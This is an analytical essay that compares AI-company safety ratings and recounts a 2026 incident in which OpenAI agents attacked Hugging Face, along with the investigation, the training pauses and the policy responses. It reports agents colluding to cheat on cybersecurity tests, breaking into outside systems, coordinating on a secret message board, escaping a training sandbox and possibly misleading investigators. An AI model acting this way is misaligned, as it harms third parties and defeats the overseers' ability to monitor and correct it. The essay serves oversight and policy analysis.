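*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) attempted to list every active project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. It found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise and found 72 across 37 countries. It classified each project by seven attributes, including size, goals, military connections and engagement with safety.

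The coders sorted projects into four safety categories. A project was "active" if it had dedicated safety work, "moderate" if it only acknowledged safety concerns, and "dismissive" if it argued that those concerns were misguided. The rest were "unspecified". Most projects were not active. The coders recorded whether safety work existed rather than whether it changed anything, so a company's project could be rated "active" for having a small safety team whose advice nobody followed.

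The surveys used only public information. Baum warned that a project's real attributes might differ from its published ones, noting that most corporate projects did not list profit as a goal, though many presumably sought it. The rise from 45 projects to 72 was mostly due to better search methods. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied these methods to the earlier period, they found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Six of those had no public presence at the time, so no survey of public sources could have found them then.

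### How the current ratings work

The broadest current rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

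Seven experts, most of them professors, graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers, averaged the graders' scores for each domain, then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI got 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Google DeepMind got 2.01, a C. Meta received a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

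Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are questionable. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised to call for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could be careful and still decline both. Some of the graders have strong public views. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website. He may be right, but the low grades partly reflect how high the graders set the standard.

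SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only safety frameworks, looking at how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds for them, reduces them, and assigns responsibility. In 2025 its researchers applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks and gave scores between 8 and 35 percent. They calculated that a company could score 52 percent by adopting the best practices already in other companies' frameworks. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging where the companies stand now. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain, but its panel does the grading.

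*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators ranging from the sources of training data to the water used in training. Only some of these matter in a crisis, such as whether a company publishes its risk thresholds, reports security incidents and protects whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the researchers had changed many indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not prove that every company became more secretive.

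Companies were asked to write their own transparency reports for this index, and those that did scored considerably higher. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to find the information themselves. A company with staff available to write a report may therefore look more open than an equally open company without them.

A fourth method is to check whether companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke its promise or that it didn't publish the evidence. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI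 highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of about 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. Secrecy may explain part of this, since publishing the details of a security system can help thieves. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks because they had no models that generate either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

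Some commitments were so vague that the scorers had trouble applying them. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 76 percent, before discussing their differences. Since companies earned about half of all the points, two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, so a different reading of one or two commitments could have changed the order.

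### Do the ratings agree with one another?

Four developers appear in all four sets of ratings, and xAI appears in three.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 35% | 46 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 35 | 83% |
| Google | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 41 | 77% |
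| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 22% | 31 | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 18% | 14 | Did not sign |

The rankings are similar. Each of the others differs from the Future of Life Institute's only in the order of two adjacent companies. But the ratings are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. All four rely heavily on what companies publish. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its evidence as well as its indicators, and two of the researchers behind the transparency index, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study.

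The ratings are much less consistent for companies outside this group. IBM has the highest score in the history of the transparency index, but it satisfied only 53 percent of the White House indicators. IBM discloses a great deal about its data and computing, while the White House commitments focus more on testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. An official who saw only one score would get a misleading picture of the company, even though neither is wrong.

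Investors have the same problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between any two, compared with above 0.9 for credit ratings. Differences in how the agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, differences in what they chose to measure for 38 percent, and differences in weighting for 6 percent.

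Weighting may matter little for the leading AI developers too. In every domain of the July index, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. OpenAI leads slightly in risk assessment, where the top three all received a C+, but almost any other weighting would leave the order unchanged. Someone who doubts the ranking therefore has more reason to question the evidence behind the grades than the weights.

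Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tended to score it well on unrelated matters. People who grade AI companies could easily do the same, particularly if they grade one company in several domains. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Publishing the grades without the graders' names would show how far the graders disagreed and whether a company's reputation was affecting its grades.

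### Do good ratings predict good conduct?

The previous edition of the safety index came out in December 2025, before the break-ins of summer 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that few of its grades were above C. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or D-.

The two companies with the best grades then had some of the most publicised failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face breach prompted a wave of admissions from developers, and lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that resulted from a testing firm's configuration errors. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, though no court has yet tested that number.

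Taken literally, this would mean that a good grade predicts bad conduct, but reported incidents are a poor measure of conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI run more of the most capable agents than most of their competitors, so they have more opportunities for something to go wrong. They also have to notice an incident and admit it before anyone can count it. Consider two hypothetical companies:

| | Real incidents | Share the company detects | Share of those it discloses | Incidents the public hears about |
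|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open company | 10 | 80% | 80% | About 6 |
| Secretive company | 30 | 30% | 20% | About 2 |

The secretive company has three times as many incidents but appears to have a third as many. If customers and regulators punish companies according to the last column, they give every company a reason to stop looking for incidents. Ratings based on documents have the opposite bias, because a company scores higher for publishing a policy whether or not anyone follows it. The Future of Life Institute uses both kinds of evidence, so disclosure can raise a company's grade in one domain and lower it in another.

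Researchers ran into a similar problem when they compared Global Health Security Index scores with how countries fared against COVID-19. The index had ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both countries suffered badly. Several early studies found that higher-scoring countries reported at least as many deaths as lower-scoring ones. But countries with good laboratories and records count more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, who were more likely to die of the disease.

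Ledesma and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody attributed to COVID-19, and adjusted for age. With these changes, countries with higher scores did better on average, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, so they had an interest in defending it. But their adjustments were reasonable, and the original result would have misled anyone who relied on official death counts. Even the corrected result is an average over many countries, so it would not have helped an American official who relied on the country's first-place ranking.

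Broken promises are a slightly better test than incidents because they are harder to hide. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the July index found that the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. But companies without a safety framework, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, had no such promise to weaken. The high grades reflected the companies' promises and gave little warning of how long those promises would last.

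The graders' written comments were more useful than their grades. The July index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but it also advised the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use began, because OpenAI's outside testing had finished only after that point. Axios covered the index on 7 July, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The institute gave OpenAI four main recommendations, so one relevant warning could be luck. Still, officials could have learned what to ask about from that recommendation, whereas the grade alone would have reassured them.

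A fair test of the ratings would specify the outcomes in advance. Researchers could record how many days each company takes to report an incident after discovering it, what share of its incidents it finds before outsiders do, and which promises it keeps by their deadlines. They could then compare these results with the grades from a year earlier. With only nine companies, the two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a weaker relationship would therefore take several years of results.

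### What other industries learned from policing themselves

Ratings can also be meant to change conduct. The American chemical industry tried to improve its own conduct through Responsible Care, a programme its trade association adopted in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to principles and codes on matters such as pollution and worker safety. At first, nobody from outside checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that ignored them.

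*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members did not cut their pollution any faster, and there was some evidence that they cut it more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. A careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to improve. The industry association later required members to be certified by outside auditors.

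The programme did have some benefit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than similar plants but had fewer accidents. Accidents are expensive for the company that has them, while neighbours suffer much of the harm from pollution. Voluntary AI safety standards may likewise do more to prevent embarrassing product failures than to prevent harm to people who are not customers.

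American nuclear power companies did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends a team that includes engineers from other companies to each plant for around two weeks. The team watches people work, reviews records and grades the plant. The institute shares the grade with the company's executives but not with the public. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and chief executives learn how they compare with their peers.

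Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s. The reviews probably helped, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much. The reviewers also needed the government's support. They criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

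The nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also rarely competed for customers, because most had local monopolies. AI developers may face a similar shared risk, but they certainly compete for customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn things that Anthropic would rather keep to itself. Outside organisations are therefore more suitable reviewers for AI, but they lack the practical experience that made the nuclear teams credible.

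### Putting evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its models, records and staff. That access should let the evaluator check claims that scorecard graders cannot. The Future of Life Institute, for example, acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its graders also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some developers pay the organisations that test their models.

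An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it breaks into computers without permission. An audit checks whether the company did what it promised, such as whether it ran the tests in its safety framework before letting thousands of employees use a model. A company could pass a good evaluation and fail an audit, or the reverse.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter lists five conditions:

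1. Evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and their payment does not depend on what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the company's board without going through management.
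4. The company cannot retaliate against them for unwelcome findings, either in court or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

A company could redact material before publication only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories include the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and two of the experts who graded companies for the safety index, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager. They also include staff of METR and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would benefit if developers had to hire more evaluators. The conditions are still sensible, and close to what people expect of financial auditors.

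The nuclear industry's reviewers keep their grades private so that plant staff will speak frankly, while the letter's signatories want the public to see the results. Secrecy worked for the nuclear industry partly because a regulator with its own inspectors backed up the reviewers. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI, so publication may be the only way to pressure a developer that ignores its evaluators' findings.

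### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors had announced.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
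| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR proposed; a second study awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

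Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. "Confidential information" could cover far more than the letter's five reasons, because almost everything unpublished inside a company is confidential.

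Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the building. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered a monitoring system switched off for a weekend. If no record survives and OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

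OpenAI clearly meets the letter's second condition, because it has chosen four organisations with different expertise. It partly meets the third, since all four expect to publish something. Independence is harder to judge, because Goodfire's work resembles ordinary contract research and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down. Protection from retaliation is also doubtful, because the contracts are short and OpenAI could drop a troublesome assessor by not renewing.

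The main dispute is over access. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the same sort of access as employees. In its announcement, as quoted by ITPro, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, as an audit would.

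Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why any bargaining was needed. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed them for improperly sharing information while working with an outside safety organisation. They may be bitter, but they know how the company deals with assessors, and their dismissal could make other employees reluctant to talk to the new assessors.

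OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for independent assessments of safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise, which he made without any such qualification. OpenAI could still keep that promise in a later phase. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers the projects a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

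Anthropic made the stronger promise first, so people should judge it on the same details: who the evaluators are, how long they stay, which records they can open, and who decides what they publish. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage the company's work, and published its own assessment. Anthropic's current safety framework also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures. But one of the safety index's graders, working from evidence up to June 2026, wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

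### What an evaluator can find

Access matters because serious misbehaviour may be very rare. If one in a million agent runs involves a break-in, a company that performs a billion runs would have about 1,000 break-ins. An evaluator who read 10,000 randomly chosen records would have only a 1 percent chance of finding any of them. To do better, the evaluator needs to search all the records for suspicious activity, test the monitoring system with planted examples, and ask employees where they would look. A company that gave evaluators only a sample it had selected could truthfully announce that outside experts had found nothing.

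Outside evaluators may also have left before a crisis begins. If Transluce and Apollo began when they signed, Transluce's six weeks would end around New Year and Apollo's four months in March 2027. If a crisis came in April, OpenAI might have no one from either organisation on site. Replacements would need days or weeks to get accounts, learn the systems and find out whom to ask. A small permanent team would therefore be more useful in an emergency than a large temporary one.

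Developers and evaluators could also decide now who may receive the evaluators' findings. The letter covers boards, "other privileged oversight bodies" and the public, but does not mention rival developers. In a joint pause, rivals would most want an independent party to confirm within hours that a company had stopped its training run, without revealing how it trains its models. An embedded evaluator could do this in a one-line message if its contract already allowed it and the rivals already trusted the evaluator.

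## How prepared expertise was used after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, so OpenAI had to bring in investigators afterwards. The three it chose already studied how AI agents misbehave, so the breach is a fair test of whether such preparation helps.

According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack grew out of a joint effort by around 1,200 agents to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The breach is therefore evidence of how people use their preparation when they have weeks to act and little damage to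 contain, but it is weaker evidence of how they would use it in a worse emergency.

### From the attack to the end of November

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during an internal test |
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out |
| July | More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
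| 29 July to mid-August | Three outside researchers spend six days in OpenAI's offices |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | The outside researchers and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace of development |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord with the White House |
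| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| 30 November | Amodei and OpenAI's leaders publish new proposals within hours of each other |

The employees' letter may not have been a response to the breach. It is dated only July and does not mention Hugging Face. The signatories worried that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand the results. Collecting more than a thousand signatures at competing companies takes time, so the organisers may well have started before the attack.

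*Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Alaga and Schuett had described a scheme for coordinated pausing three years earlier. The signatories may not have known of it, but more likely they did not consider a published paper a usable tool.

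### What the investigators had before the breach

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could pose catastrophic risks. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and joined under a contract with METR.

METR was unusually well prepared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Four of these companies had given it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for a report published in May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, METR published a proposal for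 investigating such cases, including the questions to ask and the access investigators would need.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt entered OpenAI's offices on 29 July, nine days after the company traced the attack to its own agents. People without METR's record and contacts probably could not have started so soon. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes a footnote in which the investigators wrote that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies".

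The investigators were better prepared than their methods. OpenAI eventually gave them more than 1,000 very long transcripts, which they could read only in its offices. To read them all in six days, three people would each have needed to get through about 55 a day, or one every 15 minutes for 14 hours. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it, according to Mother Jones. METR could prepare better for the next investigation by building search tools now and testing them on transcripts with planted misconduct.

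Nobody had settled the terms of an investigation beforehand, so OpenAI largely dictated them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the team to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a longer period in Redwood's copy, from 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the team could not examine the whole incident, which lasted about two months. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the part the team was allowed to study.

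OpenAI first invited the team for two days, then asked them back twice. Cotra said that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day. If the visit had ended after two days, as planned, the public would have had a much poorer account. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. The narrow scope harmed the account more than OpenAI's removals did. A standing agreement, signed before the summer, could have fixed the scope and length of the visit before either side knew whom the investigation would embarrass.

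OpenAI might have managed part of the work without METR. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged CrowdStrike, an ordinary security firm, to check its main findings. CrowdStrike could help establish which systems the agents had entered, but METR and Redwood had more experience studying why agents would do this.

### How their report reached Amodei

Amodei's first essay is the clearest documented use of prepared expertise in the episode. He published it 17 days after the METR report and linked to the report when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". His two reasons for slowing down were the breach and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also said that companies should embed evaluators, and named METR as an example.

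METR's report probably gave Amodei better evidence for a position he was already close to, much as the Harvard study did for Senator Nunn in 1991. He had been complaining since at least June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were too slow for AI, and he had signed the employees' letter in July. He could also have learned the main facts without METR, because OpenAI had already described the agents' secret message board at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's chief scientist was also hoping for a slowdown four days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

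Older work on pausing had less effect on Amodei. He mentions the 2023 public letter that called for a pause in training large models, but says the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to learn much from. As a precedent for embedded evaluators, he cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, though researchers had written about auditing AI for years and some of that work may have influenced him indirectly.

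### Did anyone use a plan for the pauses?

According to Axios, OpenAI's first pause, announced on 18 August, covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. Its September pause was broader. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, links the September pause to an agent that had escaped from a training sandbox, while Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

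Anthropic moved the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company continued small-scale research, transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was transferring more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

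These pauses look something like the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, but the parts that involve coordination are missing.

| Coordinated pausing | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| A test agreed in advance starts the pause | OpenAI reacted to its agents' conduct | Anthropic chose the date, without an incident |
| Rivals pause similar work | No rival had promised to | No rival had promised to |
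| Work resumes at an agreed safety threshold | OpenAI decided when | Anthropic will decide in January |

Neither company seems to have credited an earlier plan, so the resemblance does not show that they used one. A company could also decide on its own to stop a dangerous activity until it is safer. The developers' own safety frameworks might have supplied a plan, but before the breach the leading companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

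Google apparently carried on releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead. A company may accept such a delay once or twice, but probably not every time its staff want longer to study a model.

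### What Washington had ready

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. After the July breach, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the administration moved towards what the president called "self-policing". It could instead have asked Congress to make the June system compulsory.

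The accord of 29 September fits on one page. The six companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and to put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

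This arrangement closely resembles a 2023 proposal by Jonas Schuett, one of the two researchers behind coordinated pausing, that AI developers adopt the "three lines of defence" used by banks and other large firms. In this model, managers control the risks, a separate team checks the controls, and auditors check both. But any corporate lawyer would know the model, so the White House and the companies could have arrived at the accord without reading any research on AI governance. Evidence that they used the research could come from an early draft, or from an official who could say where the wording came from.

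Amodei's influence is more plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation, which he had proposed 17 days before the signing. The timing is consistent with influence, but he has an obvious interest in the connection and does not claim that his proposal led to the accord's steps.

Members of Congress also had bills drafted. A week after METR's findings came out, the Indian Express reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Subramanyam thought the breach could lead to legislation, and he wanted companies to be required to report such incidents. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts, with advocates attaching their proposals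 to a new problem, but the opportunity was not big enough to get a law passed. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering "an early outline" of a possible law, and thezvi's *AI #196* listed senators' calls for action but no vote.

Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. If the force wants outside advice, researchers with finished proposals have until then to supply it.

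### The claim that checklists helped

Some people told an advocate of response checklists that this kind of planning had been very helpful after the breach. The advocate had been urging AI organisations since early 2026 to prepare for a sudden crisis.

The claim is second-hand and rests on people's accounts of their own performance. The advocate named no organisation and gave no example of what anyone did faster or better. People who found their checklist useless also had less reason to get in touch. The claim is believable, since even a list of telephone numbers saves time, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how much checklists help. An organisation could provide much better evidence by publishing its checklist, the date staff wrote it, and a log of the tasks they completed in the first two days.

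### No binding rule, threshold or penalty

Preparation led to a good investigation within six weeks of the attack, but after four and a half months it had not led to a binding federal rule, a shared threshold for pausing, or a way to punish a company that ignored one.

The companies tried to fill these gaps with their proposals of 30 November. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release. He would let a regulator block training or use if the risk were unacceptable. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

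Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of this wait. If AI models became so good at research that building a successor took almost no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 new generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. Two weeks may give researchers time to notice an obvious fault, but it would do little to slow a runaway process.

OpenAI proposed capability thresholds without penalties. As Constantin notes, the company also did not say where the first threshold should be or who would check that developers respect it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did publish its own perplexity scores and ask other companies to do the same, which would let rivals compare scores even without a set threshold.

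Researchers could have done more about the threshold than about the other two gaps. If a group of engineers had defined the terms that Alaga and Schuett had left open, OpenAI and Anthropic would at least have had a specific text to accept or reject in September. Binding rules and penalties depended on Congress and a president who did not want them, and better research would probably not have changed that.

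It is uncertain when the next opportunity will come or how bad the incident that creates it will be. Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the breach a major warning in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and thinks it might be the last. This is her opinion, and smaller incidents have continued. But if she is even partly right, anyone who plans to finish a draft after the next warning may be too late.

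### Opponents of a slowdown, and critics who want more

Some opponents of binding rules think the responses already went too far. Associated Press reports that Trump promised in late September never to "stifle" AI, and ABC News reports that his administration does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. This position has some merit, because the White House had six signatures 11 weeks after the attack, and Congress rarely passes a contested law so quickly. A slowdown by American companies alone would also help their foreign competitors. But this argument mostly concerns the pace of development. A duty to report incidents, for example, would reduce the American lead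 very little.

Opponents of regulation had also prepared arguments before the breach. In October 2025, nine months earlier, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who also says that such rules would shut out smaller rivals. He adds that Amodei explains at length how to control AI, but not how to control the officials who could switch it off.

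The charge is strongest against a speed limit. If the leading companies must all wait 90 days, they stay in the same order, and none has to fear that another will suddenly pull ahead. The charge is weaker against Amodei's proposals as a whole, because the rules would bind Anthropic and spare small companies. Anthropic also delayed its own training before any law required it or any rival agreed to do the same, which a company protecting its market position would be unlikely to do. Le Pogam's question about the regulator deserves an answer whatever Anthropic's motives are. Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a model, and a right to challenge the decision quickly in court would be a sensible addition.

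Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model. What happened that autumn partly supports his view, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back without an agreement. But each company chose a delay it could tolerate. Zuckerberg's view would be harder to defend if a model needed a year of safety work while a rival was three months behind.

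Other critics think the companies' measures are too weak. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts they will constrain companies, because a company could write a report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Indian Express that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents. California and the European Union do have some requirements, so he exaggerates when he says there are none, but neither had sent anyone to inspect OpenAI's agents before they attacked.

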